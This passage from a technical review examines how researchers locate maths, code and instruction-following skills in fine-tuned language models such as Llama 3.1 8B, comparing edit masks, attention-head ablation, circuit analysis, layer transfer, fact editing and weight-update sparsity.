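minimise (1/2M) Σ (yᵢ − β − Σ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σ |xⱼ|

M is the number of evaluations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method can work if only a few heads matter and their effects are roughly additive. Recovering a signal that is mostly zeros from few measurements is called compressed sensing.

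After finding the top five heads for each skill, the team removed them from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and ran the full tests:

| Test | Before | Change without the chosen five | Change without five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 78.5 | −40.6 | −6.0 |
| Arithmetic | 85.3 | −60.2 | +0.9 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 58.4 | −11.7 | −1.2 |
| General tests, with the maths heads removed | 71.7 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

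Removing the maths heads halved the GSM8K score but did no more damage to the four general tests than removing random heads. The heads were selected using GSM8K, so the even larger loss on Arithmetic shows that they matter beyond that dataset. Replacing each head's output with its average instead of zero also lowered the GSM8K score by 36.3 points, so the damage isn't just due to zero being an unnatural output.

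Coding depends much less on a few heads in this model. That may be specific to Llama, because removing five heads from each of three Qwen models lowered MBPP scores by 35 to 49 points, to between 0 and 5%.

Bair and colleagues also say that larger models localise skills more strongly. The GSM8K results for Llama don't support this when each drop is measured as a share of the model's starting score. Removing the five heads lowered the score by 69% in the one-billion-parameter model, 62% in the three-billion model and 52% in the eight-billion model.

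### Two heads that fetch numbers

Most of the maths loss in Llama 3.1 8B comes from two heads, L16H21 and L15H13 (head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, counting from zero). Removing only these two lowered the GSM8K score by about 35 points. The other three heads in the top five are less certain. Each head was removed in only about two of the 100 evaluations, so an unimportant head could easily look important because of others removed with it. On average, only a third of the top five were also in the top five found by testing every head separately, rising to about half with 300 evaluations.

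Bair and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already found the same two heads. L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second. They seem to fetch the numbers that other parts of the model use, which would explain why the heads are necessary but not sufficient. When the team kept only the important heads for a task and switched off most of the others, performance was poor.

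*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) shows that another part of maths can depend on different components. It examines cases where a Qwen and a Llama model write the wrong sign, and finds no single head that is responsible for the error. The strongest head had less than 7% of the effect of removing feed-forward layers together. In the Qwen model, switching off every head in one late layer didn't correct any of 191 errors.

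The two number-fetching heads come before the layers where the FFG maps show specialised heads. Mahdavinia and colleagues see such heads only from layer 17 onwards, and in layers 15 and 16 the value and output masks look alike for all three skills. One possible explanation is that the base model could already fetch numbers, so the maths expert might have needed few edits there and its mask would not stand out. Nobody seems to have tested this by removing the two heads from both the base model and the maths expert. A code head, L24H31, which all four of Bair and colleagues' search methods found, does lie in the layers where the masks differ between skills.

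The head-removal results give some support to Mahdavinia and colleagues' idea that maths relies heavily on attention. But they were comparing maths with instruction following, which Bair and colleagues didn't test.

A head can also carry information about a skill without being needed for it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Boosting Large Language Models Capabilities via Attention Heads*, trained simple classifiers to find the heads in Llama 3.1 8B that best predict which of five capabilities a task requires. The classifiers identified the capability with over 70% accuracy. This shows that the heads' signals differ between tasks, but a head's signal could distinguish maths problems from other tasks without helping the model solve them.

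### Early heads that every task needs

Some heads in the first two layers turned up in the searches for several skills. Bair and colleagues call them universal heads and filtered them out of the skill-specific lists. These are the effects of removing each one from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Head | Maths | Code | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −13.2 |
| L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | −37.9 |
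| L1H31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −25.8 |

Without L1H29, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K and wrote the same prime-number function for every MBPP problem. This head clearly supports something more basic than maths or code.

The first two layers are also among the emptiest parts of the FFG masks. Removing a head also removes what it learned in pretraining, which the masks don't cover, and this fully explains the apparent conflict between the masks and the head-removal results.

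### Heads that get in the way

Removing heads can lower or raise accuracy. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing Bair and colleagues' five maths heads reduced accuracy on Arithmetic from 68% to 15%. Nguyen and colleagues removed up to three other heads from the same model and raised Arithmetic accuracy from 68.0% to 74.3%, a gain of about three standard errors with 1,000 test problems. Accuracy on MBPP also rose, from 47.8% to 53.0%.

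They offer a possible explanation in a small attention model that learns two tasks at once. Both tasks include an input U that is either 1 or −1. The first task should ignore U, while the second should multiply it by a number a. If the model multiplies U by k in both tasks, the squared errors are k² and (a − k)². Training on both tasks equally leads to the compromise k = a/2:

| | Error on first task | Error on second task |
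|---|---|---|
| After training | a²/4 | a²/4 |
| After removing the head that uses U | 0 | a² |

Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small random weights can concentrate U in one head. Removing that head makes performance perfect on the first task and much worse on the second, even though training found the best joint solution.

The proof doesn't show that this happens in real language models, but it suggests another explanation for why some FFG grafts scored slightly higher than their experts. If the gains are real, some of the reverted edits may have been useful for other kinds of examples in the training data, rather than noise.

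### Separate circuits for arithmetic and grammar

Heads and neurons work together, so some researchers map the connections between them. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, did this for ten tasks in five models, including Llama 3.1 8B. For each task they estimated how much every connection between heads and feed-forward layers affects the answer, and called the top 2.5% a circuit. They then ran the model with normal signals inside the circuit and signals from an altered prompt everywhere else. The circuit's faithfulness is

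(score with the circuit − score on the altered prompt) / (normal score − score on the altered prompt)

A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Calculations in digits and in words ("two times one plus three") had similar circuits. Spelling out the same expressions without calculating them used a different circuit, so the circuits reflect the task more than the symbols in the prompt. Arithmetic circuits were mostly of little use for grammar tasks, and grammar circuits were of little use for arithmetic. This was true even of the closely matched tasks of finding the first operation in an expression and finding the innermost phrase in a sentence.

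The separation isn't complete. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for spelling out expressions could also do calculations reasonably well. Overlap between circuits was generally low, but Kisako and colleagues warn that a few shared connections may account for much of the performance on several tasks. Two edit masks with little overlap could likewise depend heavily on the few weights they share.

These circuits neither confirm nor contradict the FFG maps. Kisako and colleagues compare arithmetic with grammar, not with code or instruction following. They also study how a finished model computes an answer rather than what fine-tuning added. Their tests required an immediate answer, and Llama 3.1 8B got only 11.4% of the word problems right under that condition. The circuits therefore reveal more about short calculations than about the step-by-step solutions that the maths expert learned to write.

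### Copying a span of layers

*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* tests much larger pieces. It compares the signals at many points in a base model and a reasoning-trained version of it, then finds the run of neighbouring layers whose relationship to the rest of the model changed most. Copying those layers into instruction-tuned models of the same design raised accuracy on 87 MATH problems by an average of 3.2 points across six models. The gains were 4.2 and 5.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder maths competition.

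In Llama 3.1 8B, the span was layers 15 to 22. It includes both number-fetching heads but also about 1.7 billion other weights, so the overlap isn't strong evidence that those heads matter for the transfer. Copying this span gave a MATH score 10.8 points higher than the average for spans of the same width elsewhere, but accuracy on AIME stayed near zero.

Copying the chosen span worked better partly because it did less damage. Across the three maths tests, the Llama model still solved 80% of the problems it had solved before the transfer, compared with 56% when the copied layers didn't overlap the chosen span. Copying layers between two fine-tuned models adds one model's edits but also removes the other's, so a span can do well partly because removing the receiving model's own edits there does little harm.

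One experiment used a base model as the recipient, as FFG does. Copying layers 8 to 14 from successive stages of Olmo 3's reasoning training into its base model raised accuracy on the 87 MATH problems by up to 14.6 points. The gain fell to 7 or 8 points for layers from the last two stages, even though the reasoning model was still improving on AIME. Later training may have made these layers depend more on changes elsewhere in the model.

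A medical version of Llama 3.1 8B gives the clearest example of edits that are sufficient but not necessary. Copying its layers 13 to 18 into the original model raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. Replacing those layers in the medical model with the original ones didn't lower its accuracy, which went from 73.0% to 73.8%, so its other layers must have been enough to support the medical skill.

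The spans broadly agree with FFG's tendency to select the middle layers. They had almost no correlation with how far the weights moved (median rank correlation −0.014), which is another reason not to read a magnitude mask as a map of a skill.

### The maps side by side

Only FFG has mapped all three skills in Llama 3.1 8B. The entries for the other methods include results from different versions of the model, and the detailed Weight Patching results come mainly from Llama 3.2 3B.

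| Method | What researchers change | What it tests | Maths | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFG (Mahdavinia and colleagues) | Revert low-scoring edits | Whether the kept edits are enough | Densest of the three masks in query and key matrices | Usually between the other two | Densest of the three in feed-forward matrices of layers 23–31 |
| Weight Patching (Sun and colleagues) | Copy a component's tuned weights into the base model | Whether its edits restore the instruction signal or later predictions | Not mapped | Not mapped | Shallow neurons for the signal, late neurons for the output |
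| Activation patching (Sun and colleagues) | Copy a component's output into the base model | Where the signal takes effect | Not mapped | Not mapped | Middle-layer heads |
| Compressed sensing (Bair and colleagues) | Switch off sets of heads | Whether the finished model needs them | Mainly L15H13 and L16H21 | Weakly concentrated in Llama, strongly in Qwen | Not tested |
| Capability enhancement (Nguyen and colleagues) | Switch off up to three heads | Whether some heads hold a task back | A few heads, different for each model | A few heads, different for each model | Not tested |
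| Circuits (Kisako and colleagues) | Replace signals outside chosen connections | Whether those connections can produce the answer | Largely separate from grammar | Not tested | Not tested |
| Layer spans (*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*) | Copy neighbouring layers from a reasoning model | Whether they improve another model | Layers 15–22 | Not tested | Not tested |

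## What an edit mask says about how a model encodes a skill

If a grafted model scores as well as the maths expert, the kept edits are enough for the skill. It is tempting to conclude that the model does maths with those weights, but that combines several claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim about the kept edits | Test | Llama masks |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: they are enough for the skill | Graft them onto the base model | Kept the score at 40% density |
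| Necessary: the expert can't do without them | Revert only them and keep every other edit | Not tested |
| Specific: they serve one skill and not others | Test each graft on other skills | Not tested |
| Unique: no other set would do | Look for a second sufficient mask with no edits in common | Not tested |
| Explanatory: they show how the skill works | Work out what they change, and predict the effect of altering them | Not tested |

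Mahdavinia and colleagues grafted their maths, code and instruction-following masks and tested each one only on its own skill.

### The tests beyond sufficiency

Testing necessity requires no training, only a graft with the opposite mask:

w = w₀ + (1 − m) ∘ Δw

At 40% density, this model would have the 60% of edits that FFG ranked lowest. If it could still do maths as well as the expert, the 40% that FFG kept would be neither necessary nor the only sufficient mask, because the other 60% would also be sufficient. This could easily happen, given that the medical version of Llama 3.1 8B kept its accuracy without the edits to six layers, even though those edits were enough to improve the original model.

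If the score collapsed instead, the result would need a control, because edits depend on one another. The partly restored models of Ye and colleagues did worse than either of the models they combined. Reverting the same number of random edits in each matrix would show how much of the damage comes from breaking up the edits, regardless of which ones are reverted.

Testing the maths graft on code would show whether the kept edits are specific to maths. A second test could check whether their positions are specific to maths, by keeping the maths expert's edits at the positions in the code mask. If the maths score barely changed, the positions would have little to do with maths. This second test would be most informative at about 5% density, where the choice of edits clearly matters.

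The Llama results suggest that more than one mask can keep a skill. The magnitude and FFG masks both kept the maths skill at 40% density, even though the magnitude mask keeps about 30% of the edits in the first layer's query matrix and FFG keeps 1%. The two masks must share many edits elsewhere, so the results don't show that two completely separate masks would both keep the skill.

An explanation would have to be much more specific than a map. For example, it might include a hypothesis that the edits to one head make that head attend to the quantities in a word problem, and a prediction of which problems the model would get wrong without those edits. Mahdavinia and colleagues suggest that some late heads specialise in one skill, which could be a starting point, but they didn't test this by removing or altering those heads.

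### The base model's share of the score

Even the sufficiency result is hard to interpret without the base model's score. Mahdavinia and colleagues describe the HumanEval scores of their non-coding experts as near zero, but their own table shows that this is true of only two of the four:

| Expert | HumanEval | HumanEval+ (stricter tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.788 | 0.744 |
| Maths | 0.700 | 0.659 |
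| Precise instruction following | 0.688 | 0.632 |
| General instruction following | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Knowledge recall | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The maths and precise instruction-following experts had no code dataset. Some of the maths data, from NuminaMath-TIR, contains short Python programs, which may have helped the maths expert. But the instruction-following expert did almost as well at coding after only 234 steps of training on prompts with formatting constraints. It can't have learned to program from those prompts, so much of the coding ability must have been in the base model.

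The zeros probably reflect the format of the answers. HumanEval credits a problem if any of ten sampled programs passes, so a score of zero means that no sampled program passed on any of the 164 problems. A model that had become bad at coding would still solve a few easy ones. The same two experts scored 0.575 and 0.589 on GSM8K, so they hadn't generally broken down. They may have surrounded their code with text that the test software couldn't run. Reading a few of their answers would show whether they did.

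If format can reduce a score to zero, part of the code expert's training may have taught it to present programs in a form that runs. A code mask therefore locates what fine-tuning added or what it brought out of the abilities the model already had, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

The fairest measure of what a mask preserves is its share of the gain from fine-tuning:

share of gain kept = (graft − base) / (expert − base)

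Suppose the base model scored 0.700 on HumanEval, the same as the maths expert. A graft that scored 0.744 would keep 94% of the code expert's score but only half of its gain over the base model. An empty mask would keep 89% of the score and none of the gain. The whole gain would be about 14 problems, less than two standard errors, so there would be very little for a code map to locate.

The other experts give a rough idea of the floor for each skill:

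| Benchmark | Expert in that skill | Best of the other four experts | Second score as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.316 | 0.199 | 63% |
| IFEval | 0.717 | 0.538 | 75% |
| GSM8K | 0.757 | 0.594 | 78% |
| HumanEval | 0.788 | 0.700 | 89% |

Maths has the clearest gain to locate, since a gap of 0.117 on 5,000 MATH problems is far too large to be chance. But other experts are an imperfect substitute for the base model, because their training can also raise or lower a score. On IFEval, the knowledge expert scored 0.538 and the maths expert 0.257, and the base model could be near either. The best fix would be to report the base model's score twice, once with the experts' prompt and once with a few worked examples that show the expected format.

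FFG's lead over the magnitude mask at low density doesn't depend on the floor, because both grafts start from the same base model.

The base model's contribution is also why the early heads that every skill needs can sit in a nearly empty part of the map.

### Locating a fact and changing it

Research on factual knowledge has found a similar gap between where a model stores a fact and where editing its weights is effective. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two locations for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights.

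They used causal tracing to locate a fact. They added noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original signals in a few neighbouring feed-forward layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They used ROME to change a fact, which rewrites one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a new answer.

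ROME did not work best in the layers where tracing has the largest effect, though it should have if a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. In the layer ROME normally edits, a larger tracing effect went with slightly less success (a correlation of −0.13).

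The first of these results is a little less striking than it looks, because ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also used four editing methods to erase facts, strengthen them and make several other changes. Across these experiments, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

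They suggest this happens because an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute to the residual stream: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that tracing and editing may be suited to different questions. If so, a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Edit masks show something different again, namely where training happened to put useful changes. Fine-tuning could likewise improve maths by changing layers that contributed little to it before.

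Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the argument with an experiment on truthfulness. They started with an existing method that edits 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model. The method selects the heads whose signals best distinguish true answers from false ones, then shifts those signals towards the true answers. This made the model more truthful, while editing 16 random heads in the same way often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the selected heads have a special role in truthfulness.

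Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, instead of using the simple shift. With these edits, the random sets were often as effective as the selected heads, and about as effective as fine-tuning without restricting it to particular heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that worked equally well alone, none of which had stood out in the original search.

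This doesn't apply directly to FFG, which has much less freedom because it can only choose among the expert's existing edits. But it suggests a stricter test of uniqueness for a *skill* rather than for one expert. One could freeze the weights in the maths mask, fine-tune the base model on maths again, and see whether the remaining weights learn the skill equally well. Panigrahi and colleagues' results suggest that they might, since training only the biases gave nearly the full QNLI score even though the biases had failed as a graft.

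### Few changed weights in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seemed to make skills easier to locate, because most of the weights appear not to change at all. In their 2025 work on small subnetworks, Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only about 5–30% of the weights had changed. Supervised fine-tuning had changed 85–94%. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread fairly evenly over almost all the matrices, and the edits in each matrix had nearly full rank, so the set of changed weights was small but had no obvious location.

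Grafting can't test such a mask, because keeping every changed weight just gives back the trained model. Mukherjee and colleagues instead repeated the training with all the other weights frozen. In one of their two experiments, the new model scored 72.2% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.8% for the model from the first run. About 90% of the new model's weights were within 0.00001 of the first model's, but roughly 80% of all weights had to match because they hadn't changed in the first run and were frozen in the second. Only about half of the weights that could change ended up that close.

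The team suspected that the sparsity came mainly from training on text similar to what the model already writes. Later work suggests rounding as the cause. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the sparse updates in its experiments came from bfloat16, the 16-bit number format used in training. Repeating the training with 32-bit numbers gave models with identical performance and no sparsity.

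*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains why few weights change at each step of RL training. In models from three families, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one step to the next. A 16-bit weight changes only if the update is larger than about 1/256 of the weight's size, which is 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical Adam step is about 0.000003 and the largest possible step is about ten times that, so a single step is too small to change that weight.

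Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, so small steps can add up. About 26 typical steps in the same direction would change the 16-bit version of that weight, but steps in unrelated directions mostly cancel. This may be why supervised fine-tuning changes so many more weights than reinforcement learning, even at similar learning rates. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues compared each step's gradient with the running average of earlier gradients. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and about zero in reinforcement learning.

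Rounding doesn't explain which weights change. Zhu and colleagues found that this depends on the base model, and that changes tended to fall outside the "principal" weights, the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each base matrix.

The optimiser also matters, since plain SGD changed far fewer weights than AdamW for about the same maths score. The number of changed weights therefore depends heavily on the number format, learning rate and optimiser, so it is a poor measure of how compactly a model encodes a skill.

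### Whether single weights are the right unit

A mask keeps or reverts each weight separately. For some matrices, this is an arbitrary way to divide up an edit. For example, Zhu and colleagues rotated a head's value and output matrices together, which changes the weights without changing what the model computes.

Suppose fine-tuning changed one value weight by 0.020 and left the weight below it alone. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same edit consists of two changes of 0.014:

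| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Edit before rotation | 0.020 | 0 |
| Edit after rotation | 0.014 | 0.014 |

A one-weight mask can keep the whole edit in the first version but only part of it in the second, although the full edit has the same effect on the model in both. This may be one reason the masks look random inside the value and output matrices of the first 16 layers. Feed-forward neurons are less arbitrary, because SiLU acts on each gate value separately, and mixing the values would change what the model computes.

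Models may also use the same weights for many purposes. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with others. If two directions overlap by 0.1, a feature with strength 5 adds 0.5 to the measured strength of the other feature.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, argue that this limits what any selection of weights can achieve. They had earlier recommended finding the neurons relevant to a task and updating only those. They now think that pruning or dividing up weights can't fully separate a task's features from unrelated ones, and they apply the criticism to methods that discard most fine-tuning edits, as FFG does at high sparsity. Their argument relies on an idealised model with one imaginary row of weights per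 feature, so it gives a theoretical reason for doubt but doesn't measure how much a mask mixes skills.

One response is to train models in which single weights are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) does this by forcing most of the weights in small language models to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The paper traces how a model decides whether to close a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. The few connections involved still did the task without the rest of the model, and the model failed when they were deleted. These results explain how the model does the task and give evidence that those connections are both sufficient and necessary for it. But sparser models were less capable at a given size, and it was hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Llama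 3.1 8B has eight billion weights and was not trained to be sparse.

Parameter decomposition analyses an ordinary model in units other than single weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces and learns which pieces the model needs for each input. A piece can involve every weight in the matrix, and one weight can belong to many pieces. The method recovered known mechanisms in small test models. Applied to edits, it could assign part of a weight's change to maths and part to answer format, whereas a mask has to keep or revert the whole change.

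### Questions that a map of edits can answer

Single weights are still a reasonable unit for merging. Merging methods combine experts weight by weight, and experts from the same base model share the same arrangement of weights, however arbitrary it is, so conflicting edits to the same weight are a problem for the merged model. If several masks preserve the maths skill, an engineer can choose the one that interferes least with the coding skill.

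A list of changed weights can also be useful without interpretation. Miahi and Belilovsky used one to keep copies of a model up to date while it trains. For a model with seven billion weights, sending only the changed 16-bit values takes about 140 MB instead of 14 GB, and the copy is identical to the original.

Some questions about post-training are about the edits themselves, such as which changes a maths expert can lose, or whether a later round of training has overwritten the ones that matter. For these questions, a map should leave out an essential head that fine-tuning never needed to change.

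Knowing where useful changes usually fall can also guide training. Zhu and colleagues used the base model's weights to choose which weights to train during reinforcement learning. Training about 70% of them, chosen to favour small and non-principal weights, closely reproduced ordinary training and reached similar accuracy. Training only the principal half gave the worst results of the masks they compared. They did not need to know what any weight computes to predict which ones had to be trainable.
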